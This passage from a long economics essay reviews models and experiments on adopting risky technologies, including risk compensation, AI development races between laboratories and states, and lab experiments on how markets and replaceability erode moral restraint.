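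That reasoning depends on improvement continuing forever at almost the discount rate, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact dates. It also depends on a disaster doing more damage than the technology is worth. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, adoption should still be gradual, but faster if the technology improves faster.

Firms follow the same rule as society but count only the part of the damage they would bear. In the last row of the table, the damage would be four times the sector's output, and firms would bear half of it. They therefore complete adoption 12 years too early in the slower case and 19 years too early in the faster one.

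Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the most harmful sector could be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by banning the technology in the most harmful sectors for a time and leaving the others free to choose.

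### Learning only through use

In this model, society is just as likely to find out about a disaster if nobody has adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that society may instead have to discover harms by using the technology. He assumes that if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first of two periods equals the share of society that has adopted it. Society therefore learns for certain whether the technology is harmful if everyone adopts it, and learns nothing if nobody does.

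Suppose full adoption of a technology brings benefits of $100 million per period, with a 35% chance that the technology also does $300 million of damage per period. The expected damage is $105 million, so a society that could not learn whether the technology is harmful would not adopt it. If the society can learn this by using the technology, and can withdraw it later, it should adopt fully at once. It expects to lose $5 million in the first period, but it then has a 65% chance of gaining $100 million in the second.

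In the same example, a society that cannot withdraw the technology should start at about 46% adoption. This gives it a reasonable chance of discovering the harm and limits how much of that harm becomes permanent. If the chance of harm is 30%, a society that could not learn from use would adopt fully, while one that can learn but cannot reverse its choice should start at about 58%. Learning through use can therefore speed up adoption when society is pessimistic about harm and slow it down when society is optimistic.

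The disagreement is mainly about whether information arrives with time or with use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many physical products, but expects them to miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

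The better assumption depends on the harm. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where people can see trouble developing and respond. His argument is much weaker for an escaped virus, because the use that reveals the danger may also cause the catastrophe. But waiting alone will not reveal much about a laboratory procedure that nobody performs, so the useful information about such dangers has to come from tests that cannot cause the disaster.

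Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a firm can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as new information arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The regulator can leave a firm below the cap alone, since a firm that underweights harm but still holds back has probably seen a good reason to. Holding back also preserves the option of stopping at a lower level, which matters because firms in the model can never scale back down.

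### When users take more risk because they are safer

So far, users have decided only whether to adopt a technology. They can also decide how much risk to take when using it, and may take more as it becomes safer. Economists call this offsetting behaviour or risk compensation.

The best-known evidence comes from Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car safety rules, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman found that more deaths among people outside cars offset the fall in deaths among people inside them. If Peltzman was right, the rules moved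 risk from users to bystanders.

Robertson disputed this, and later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated a substantial effect, though imprecisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some offsetting, but with aggregate data. Researchers can't tell from national or state totals whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who took more risks. Partial offsetting seems most likely for ordinary driving.

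Racing drivers appear to offset more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties about the same. Trammell attributes the difference to how much performance people are giving up for safety. A racing driver may win by going slightly faster, while an airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes.

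In his model, a developer chooses how capable to make an AI system. In a simple version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is capability and *S* is the amount of safety work. Catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and avoiding it is worth *C* + 1, where the 1 is the value of life without the system.

The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − 1, or no system at all if *S* is 1 or less. With *S* at 1, survival is certain. With *S* at 2, the developer builds a system and the chance of survival falls to 61%. Doubling *S* again to 4 lowers the chance of survival to 47%, because the developer raises capability from 1 to 3. More safety work has made catastrophe more likely, even though the developer would suffer it too.

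This continues only while extra capability is worth having. If capability above 3 adds no benefit, raising *S* to 8 brings the chance of survival back up to 69%, and raising *S* to 30 brings it to 90%. Trammell didn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. He suspected that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, which would leave little room for offsetting, but he thought this might change if systems came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

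Offsetting also makes unsafe adoption last longer. If users' extra risk-taking cancels half the yearly rate of improvement, the accident probability halves every 10 years instead of every 5, and unsafe adoption in the $100 example lasts 33 years instead of 16.6.

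## Theory: what competition changes

None of the calculations so far depended on what other users did. Now suppose the user in the $100 example has a rival with the same choice. If only one of them adopts the technology, the adopter takes $200 from the other, perhaps by winning over customers. If both adopt or both abstain, neither takes anything.

Adopting is now worth $300 to her whatever the rival does. She gets the $100 benefit either way, and she also takes $200 from the rival if it abstains or avoids losing $200 if it adopts. Both their thresholds rise from 1% to 3%. Society's threshold stays at 0.1% because the $200 just moves between them. Society's largest net loss per use rises from $900 to $2,900, because at an accident risk just below 3%, each use brings $100 and causes expected accident losses of about $3,000.

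The rivals can also hurt themselves. At an accident probability of 2%, each user's own risk is $200. Leaving bystanders out entirely, the results are:

| | Rival adopts | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She adopts | Both lose $100 | She gains $100, rival loses $200 |
| She abstains | She loses $200, rival gains $100 | Both get $0 |

Each rival does better by adopting, whatever the other does. So both adopt and both lose $100, though they would have lost nothing if neither had adopted. This happens even if *X* is zero. In that case, the maximum loss for a user without a rival is zero, but competition raises it to $200 per use, the size of the relative gain.

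*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) makes the same point about states. Even when an accident harms only the state that causes it, competition can push both sides into risks that leave them worse off than if they could commit to caution. The paper mentions the American military's rapid switch from biplanes to jets during the Second World War as an example of a risk that falls mainly on the state taking it. Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the war.

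Relative gains also prolong unsafe adoption, whereas a larger private benefit does not. If *p* halves every 5 years, it takes 24.5 years to fall from 3% to 0.1%, compared with 16.6 years from 1%. Full liability also no longer prevents unsafe adoption. A user who pays for everything bystanders lose still adopts whenever *p* is below 0.3%, three times society's threshold, because she doesn't have to compensate the rival for the customers she takes.

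Between 1% and 3%, both rivals would gain from an enforceable agreement to abstain. Below 1%, they have no reason to make one. At 0.5%, for example, each gains $50 when both adopt, but each use costs bystanders $450. An agreement the rivals make for their own sake therefore protects bystanders only in the more dangerous part of the range.

An accident may hurt the rival too. Suppose that either user's accident costs each of them $10,000. Her threshold is still 3%, because abstaining would not prevent the rival's accidents. But if both adopt at 2%, each is now a bystander to the other's accidents as well. Each bears an expected cost of $200 from their own accidents and $200 from the other's, for a net loss of $300 instead of $100. In most formal models of technology races, a disaster likewise ruins everyone in the race.

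### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, and each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for all the teams. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

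Suppose enmity is full, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team can see how capable the others are. The strongest team can then choose only as much safety as its lead over the second team and still be sure of winning. If it chose more, the second team could win by dropping nearly all its own safety. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the average lead is one sixth, and the chance is 83%.

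If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. These are equilibrium results, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Ignorance lowers the risk because a small cut in safety then improves a team's odds of winning only slightly, whereas the same cut may decide the race when everyone can see who is ahead.

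Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. If two teams each value the other's safe victory half as much as their own, they take no risk when they have no information, but still run a 42% chance of disaster when they have full information.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and that the danger grows as teams know more about one another's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses only once, so none can wait or slow down after seeing a rival do so.

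### Leaders and laggards

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states gradually learn about a technology that would give a decisive advantage to the first to use it successfully. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without any risk. Losing to the rival is bad for a state, but a disaster is always worse.

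Whether the lagging state takes more risk depends on enmity, meaning how bad it would be to lose, and on how well its less advanced technology works. The lagging state waits if it could tolerate its rival's victory or if its technology would probably fail. In these cases the danger increases if the lagging state catches up, because both states then start using versions they have not mastered.

But if losing would be terrible and the inferior technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard takes the risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the former laggard can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. In one illustrative example, catching up cuts the chance of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. Stafford and colleagues expect that the United Kingdom would hardly sacrifice safety to overtake the United States in developing a weapon, while Russia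 might.

A reckless laggard can also make the leader reckless. The leader would suffer from a disaster caused by the laggard, so it may use a risky version of the technology to win before the laggard causes one. If each state's accidents harmed only itself, the leader would not have this motive, but it would still want to win.

Rivalry also strengthens the offsetting behaviour described earlier. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology if the chance of disaster from doing so is above about 20%, but both use it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. Reducing this risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the whole race more dangerous. When enmity is higher, states use their most powerful versions even when the danger is greater. Safety improvements are then more likely to help, because states have less caution to give up.

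Where the model has more than one equilibrium, the results describe the least dangerous one, so a real race could be more dangerous. Taken literally, they imply that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the results so generally, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective.

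### When firms race and when they pace

Firms can also slow down, then speed up again if their rivals do not follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. The *safety threshold* is the highest level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop at full speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may increase the further above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

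*Racing* means developing at full speed. *Pacing* means holding development to the speed at which safety improves, which keeps two equally advanced firms exactly at the threshold. If one firm is ahead, pacing lets the other catch up first.

The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with what a firm earns by going faster. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 12% and lowers its rival's by 6%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the maximum speed, and that the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold.

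If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half-year's worth of capability every year. After subtracting the damage from the rival's progress, this adds about 3% a year to profit growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up about 6% a year. These two figures separate three regions:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibrium | Better for two level firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Racing only | Racing |
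| 3% to 6% a year | Either racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 6% a year | Pacing only | Pacing |

In the middle region, the firms have a coordination problem. In one of the paper's examples from this region, two firms that are level would each earn 16% more over time if both paced than if both raced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced.

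Firms have more reason to pace themselves when the danger is greater, which partly supports Garfinkel's view that danger deters users. A disaster would cost the firms their own profits, so even a firm that expects its rival to race does better by slowing down for a while if disaster is likely enough. But moderate dangers do not deter them. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, the firms race and would not want an agreement to do otherwise, even though this gives a 45% chance of disaster within 30 years.

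Even a serious danger may not stop firms that are already far above the threshold, because safety would take a long time to catch up with their existing systems. A leader in that position may prefer to keep racing and enjoy its lead while it lasts.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because it leaves less to gain by racing. If safety advances at three quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example fall to 1.5% and 3%. A hazard rate of 2% then allows pacing as well as racing. At nine tenths of the maximum speed, the same hazard rate allows only pacing.

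Fast safety progress does not always end a race. The example assumes that the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises gradually, fast safety progress keeps racing firms close to the threshold, where there is little danger to deter them. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the profits above and a discount rate of 8%, racing remains an equilibrium if each year's worth of capability above the threshold adds no more than about 0.24 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate.

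### Hidden progress and mistrust

Firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race permanently if either starts racing. The threat works only if they notice the racing in time. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after developing it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival cannot take that lead away afterwards.

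In the example with safety at half speed and an 8% discount rate, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about three and a half years at a hazard rate of 3.5% a year, and about 19 years at 5%. The firms can tolerate a longer delay at the higher rate because a secret race is more dangerous to the firm that starts it. Below 3%, the firms do not want to pace even with no delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms in the middle region could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track and reveal their internal progress.

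The role of monitoring is less simple in their other model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). There, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition makes them push the technology further, but only up to a limit. In one example, firms that always split the market equally stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If market share depends on capability, they may continue until it reaches 0.8. Beyond that point, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, because the rival no longer gains enough from continuing alone.

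If news that one firm has stopped travels too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium again. With faster news, every race ends, but each firm would rather the other stopped first, so both may continue for a while after they should have stopped. This delay shrinks as news travels faster.

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Now suppose each thinks the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. The race can end with both firms stopping on a date they both expect, or with one stopping first and hoping the other follows. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But each firm is also more tempted to let the expected date pass and wait for proof that the other has stopped.

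More transparency can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three units of time on average, two rational firms can still stop together, though they may also race. If it takes one unit, they race forever in every equilibrium. If it takes half a unit, racing is no longer the only possible outcome, because stopping first has become worthwhile. If the firm puts that chance below about 5%, no speed of monitoring helps.

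This is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information increases risk, because the two models involve different information. In their model, teams learn how capable the others are, and therefore how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which lets them respond to its restraint. An evaluator inside a laboratory might reveal both kinds of information.

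Danger restrains competing firms only if slowing down makes them safer. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a case in which it doesn't, and greater danger makes firms less cautious. In this case, the danger remains after every firm has stopped, and nothing reduces it. Each firm weighs the extra profit from continuing against the *additional* danger, but the existing danger already makes its future worth less, so it has less to lose. Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and each further year of development raises the hazard rate by one percentage point. A firm whose profit would grow by 7% a year stops if the existing hazard rate is 5%, but continues if it is 15%.

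### An illustrative calculation for AI laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how much difference a common speed limit could make to three competing AI laboratories, using the kind of model he used for risk ceilings. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

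The period in question starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Arriving early does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
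| Common rule that is best for the laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing laboratories would behave that way. The calculation therefore estimates how much laboratories would slow down under a common rule if these assumptions were right, and does not predict how fast they will really go.

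Its more useful result compares incentives. A racing laboratory delays another month only if doing so removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, 0.25 points are enough to offset the cost of waiting for future profits. Each racing laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples its requirement to 0.75 points, and the prize adds the other 7.5.

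The prize's share of the catastrophe risk is harder to determine. The prize and laboratories' failure to count all the hazard they create multiply each other's effects, so the share depends on which is removed first. If the prize's reward for speed is removed first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If laboratories first have to count all the hazard, removing the reward eliminates only 39% of the original difference. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. When he instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

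Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Requiring all three to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power has a similar effect, lowering the chance to about 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories did not also race faster. For this reason Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement among technology companies that sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

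In this model, publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would speed up or endanger all of them equally. In practice, laboratories would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published ones.

Under some other assumptions, the calculation has no solution. If the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no reward for speed makes laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on capability.

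### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In Gan's calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each additional laboratory gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each laboratory then takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates. These figures assume that adding laboratories does not increase the total hazard if everyone keeps the same speed. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed source of danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories.

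Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster once it is built.

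Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. This resembles the $100 example at 2%, where both rivals adopt and both lose. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public competitor can improve matters in some circumstances.

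In other models, the number of competitors matters less. In a three-state version of Stafford and colleagues' model, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader with two laggards. Safety there depends on which states are desperate and which have usable technology. The reasoning that makes firms stop in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to more than two firms, provided that all of them see immediately when one stops.

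The models suggest that more competitors usually increase the danger when each decides alone and cannot respond to the others. If competitors can observe and respond to one another's restraint, the effect of more competitors depends on how well they do so. A merger might therefore reduce the danger, but so might better monitoring, which would not give one firm control of the market.

### Disasters that spare the racers

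In most of these models, the disaster ruins the racers too, which makes them more cautious than many real users would be. The models show how competition can override a user's fear of her own losses, but they leave out most of the harm to bystanders.

Even the solutions in these models are judged by what is best for the racers. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' combined value, so the 6% chance of catastrophe is the level of risk that suits them. He leaves out the benefits that customers would get from AI in the meantime, which might favour going faster, and the lives and property that others would lose, which would favour going slower. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about any of society's losses.

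The omission matters most for disasters that firms would survive. In the example with safety at half speed, firms do not race if they face a hazard rate above 6% a year. If disasters happen at 8% a year, but only one in four destroys the firms and the others harm only the public, the firms face a hazard rate of 2% a year. They race, and neither would want an agreement to slow down. If no disaster harmed the firms, they would race however dangerous the technology was to everyone else.

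## Experiments with paid participants

The race models assume that people give up safety when a rival might beat them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people making that choice for small amounts of real money. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company racing for technological supremacy.

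In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved her one and a half. Unsafe also earned her more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if her rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if her rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

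Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of losing everything she had earned in the race, but only if she won. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this loss, depending on her group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han give formulas for what a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one choice throughout:

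| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 points | 27 points | 7 points |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 points | 49 points | 12 points |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

At 60%, two players who always play Safe earn more than twice as much as two who always play Unsafe. But a player whose rival always plays Unsafe still does better by playing Unsafe too. Two firms that would both prefer pacing but may end up racing face much the same coordination problem.

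### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. Participants' choices between safer and riskier gambles before the race did not predict how they played in it.

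The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the averages are clear.) This suggests that a user's own risk deters her somewhat, as Garfinkel argues. But the 10% group also took part at a later date, and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with only 23% of the 60% group. Once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

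The paper's main claims come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the predictions failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, people tended to copy their rivals. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. But in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high. The *p*-value was 0.057, so if there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

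The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but even this result has a *p*-value of 0.113, or 0.048 if the model includes the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the published coefficients add up to the opposite result, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. A simpler model, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, also estimates slightly more Unsafe play among those ahead, but the difference is not reliable.

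People who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more Unsafe choices later, but this link weakens to borderline significance in the fullest model. With so many predictors and combinations, a few will look important by chance, so testing these links requires repeating the experiment with the predictions written down first. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating the links as causal, because everything both players have done so far can influence the next move.

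Some people who played Unsafe from behind may have been avoiding risk rather than making a desperate attempt to catch up. Losers face no risk, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for Unsafe play without danger to herself. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then always plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind and earns about 17 points on average, while one who plays Unsafe from the start earns only 7.

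Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to what a rival does, but it cannot show how much more risk they take than they would alone. Only the participants themselves were at risk, so it also cannot show what people do when strangers bear the danger.

### Trading a mouse's life

Economists have studied harm to third parties mostly through markets. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people in Germany choose between money and the life of a healthy mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would normally have killed them. The experimenters bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

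When 124 people decided alone whether to accept €10 and let a mouse die, 46.0% took the money. In another group, each seller bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers, or 72.2%, agreed to take €10 or less at least once. In a market with many traders, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

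This comparison changes two things at once, because the people deciding alone chose once and the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two in an experiment with 666 participants in Zurich. They offered people a share of 20 Swiss francs, and if someone took the money, the experimenters withheld a 60-franc donation that would have paid for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The following percentages of participants were willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less:

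| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, so the increase came from repetition.

Part of that increase arises because the ten-round figures include anyone who accepted 10 francs or less in even one round. If each person's median price is used instead, the figures fall to 57.1% and 56.6%, still well above the one-round results. Many people's prices varied between rounds, but people did not become steadily more selfish. Among the 57 people who decided alone and changed their price at least once, 51 accepted 10 francs or less in their most selfish round, but only 24 did so in their most generous one. Bartling and colleagues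 suggest that people may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

This matters for unsafe adoption because users often face the same choice repeatedly. A laboratory that rejects most dangerous experiments can still cause a disaster by running one.

Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, went further and argued that Falk and Szech's results support the opposite conclusion. Bartling and colleagues said, more cautiously, that neither experiment showed markets eroding morals, but that other markets still might.

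### Paying to avoid harm

Sellers in a real market can sometimes charge more for a safer product. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) built a laboratory market in which firms could either produce cheaply and harm a third party or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms kept choosing the costlier method and many consumers kept paying extra for it. An earlier version of the study, by Bartling and Weber (2013), reports that this mostly continued when more sellers competed or consumers had less information. The results also varied widely between countries.

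Concern for others did not disappear when these firms competed. One likely reason is that a careful firm could recover some of its costs from customers who shared its concern. In the race experiment, players who chose Safe fell behind and nobody paid them for it. So competition probably does less damage to safety when buyers can recognise a safer product and are willing to pay for it. Buyers of clothes or coffee might plausibly do so, but buyers of weapons are much less likely to, because they want an advantage over a rival.

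### One person among eight

Abstaining also feels less worthwhile if someone else will do the harm anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this with another version of the mouse experiment in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They put 128 people in groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died.

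A person who refuses can therefore save the mice only if the other seven refuse too. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone about one mouse. The difference is moderate (*p* = 0.04). The people deciding alone appear to be the same 124 as in Falk and Szech's original experiment. If that group happened to be unusually kind to mice, both studies would overstate their effects.

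All the mice in every group died, but we can infer little from this about how the excuse changed people's behaviour. Even if everyone in the groups had been as reluctant as the people deciding alone, a group would have had less than a 1% chance of saving its mice, because all eight people had to refuse. Similarly, when one user of a technology is enough to cause a disaster, the refusal of half the potential users does little to prevent it.

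Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive took the money more often. The researchers asked about this after people had chosen, so some may have played down their influence to excuse their choice. Even so, most overestimated it. Half gave themselves more than a 10% chance of being decisive, while the real chance, given how people chose, was about 0.2%. Even more people might have taken the money if their beliefs had been accurate.

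Of the participants who were certain that refusing would not save the mice, 17.9% refused anyway. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of people follow a rule against killing regardless of the consequences. They also estimate from their model that only 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. If so, replaceability has a far larger effect than the direct comparison suggests, but nobody in the experiment faced that choice, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

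The researchers found the same main effect when people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to children with cancer. When people repeated the experiment, those in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not, on average. In a further version, group members chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. Once someone had taken the money, almost nobody later in the sequence refused it. Uninvolved observers predicted others' choices much as the participants did, which suggests that participants were not just inventing convenient beliefs.

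### Norms and larger markets

People may use this excuse less when they agree that the act is wrong. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone could replace them. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are less firm, saying that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

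The more cautious wording seems right. Falk and colleagues found that the excuse had an effect even though many people surely think it is wrong to gas a healthy mouse for €10. Agreeing that an act is wrong doesn't stop people from doing it, either. In Zurich, 61 of 62 students expected others to call it inappropriate to take 20 francs instead of funding the leprosy operation. Yet 62% of the people who decided once and alone were willing to give up the operation for 20 francs or less.

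Replaceability may have a greater effect in larger markets. In the bargaining experiments, each pair could make only one trade, so refusing prevented it. Giorgia Romagnoli presented an experiment at the University of Bologna in which traders could trade several units each, so another trader could make the trades that a scrupulous one refused. Romagnoli and her co-authors found that moral restraint disappeared in these markets, mainly because participants thought others would trade if they did not.

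The least scrupulous traders can also determine the total harm in such a market, even if everyone else holds back. Participants came to believe that others were less moral than they were. This would make the excuse more convincing the next time, and some of the loss of restraint did persist after the market ended. A laboratory that sees only its rivals' most reckless decisions could form the same mistaken impression.

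### From the laboratory to firms and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the race experiment, participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5. Multiplying the benefit and all the losses by a million would leave the thresholds in the adoption calculation unchanged, but there is no reason to expect that people's choices would also stay the same. Someone who gambles with £2 may be far more careful when a company is at stake, or far more determined to save it from a rival.

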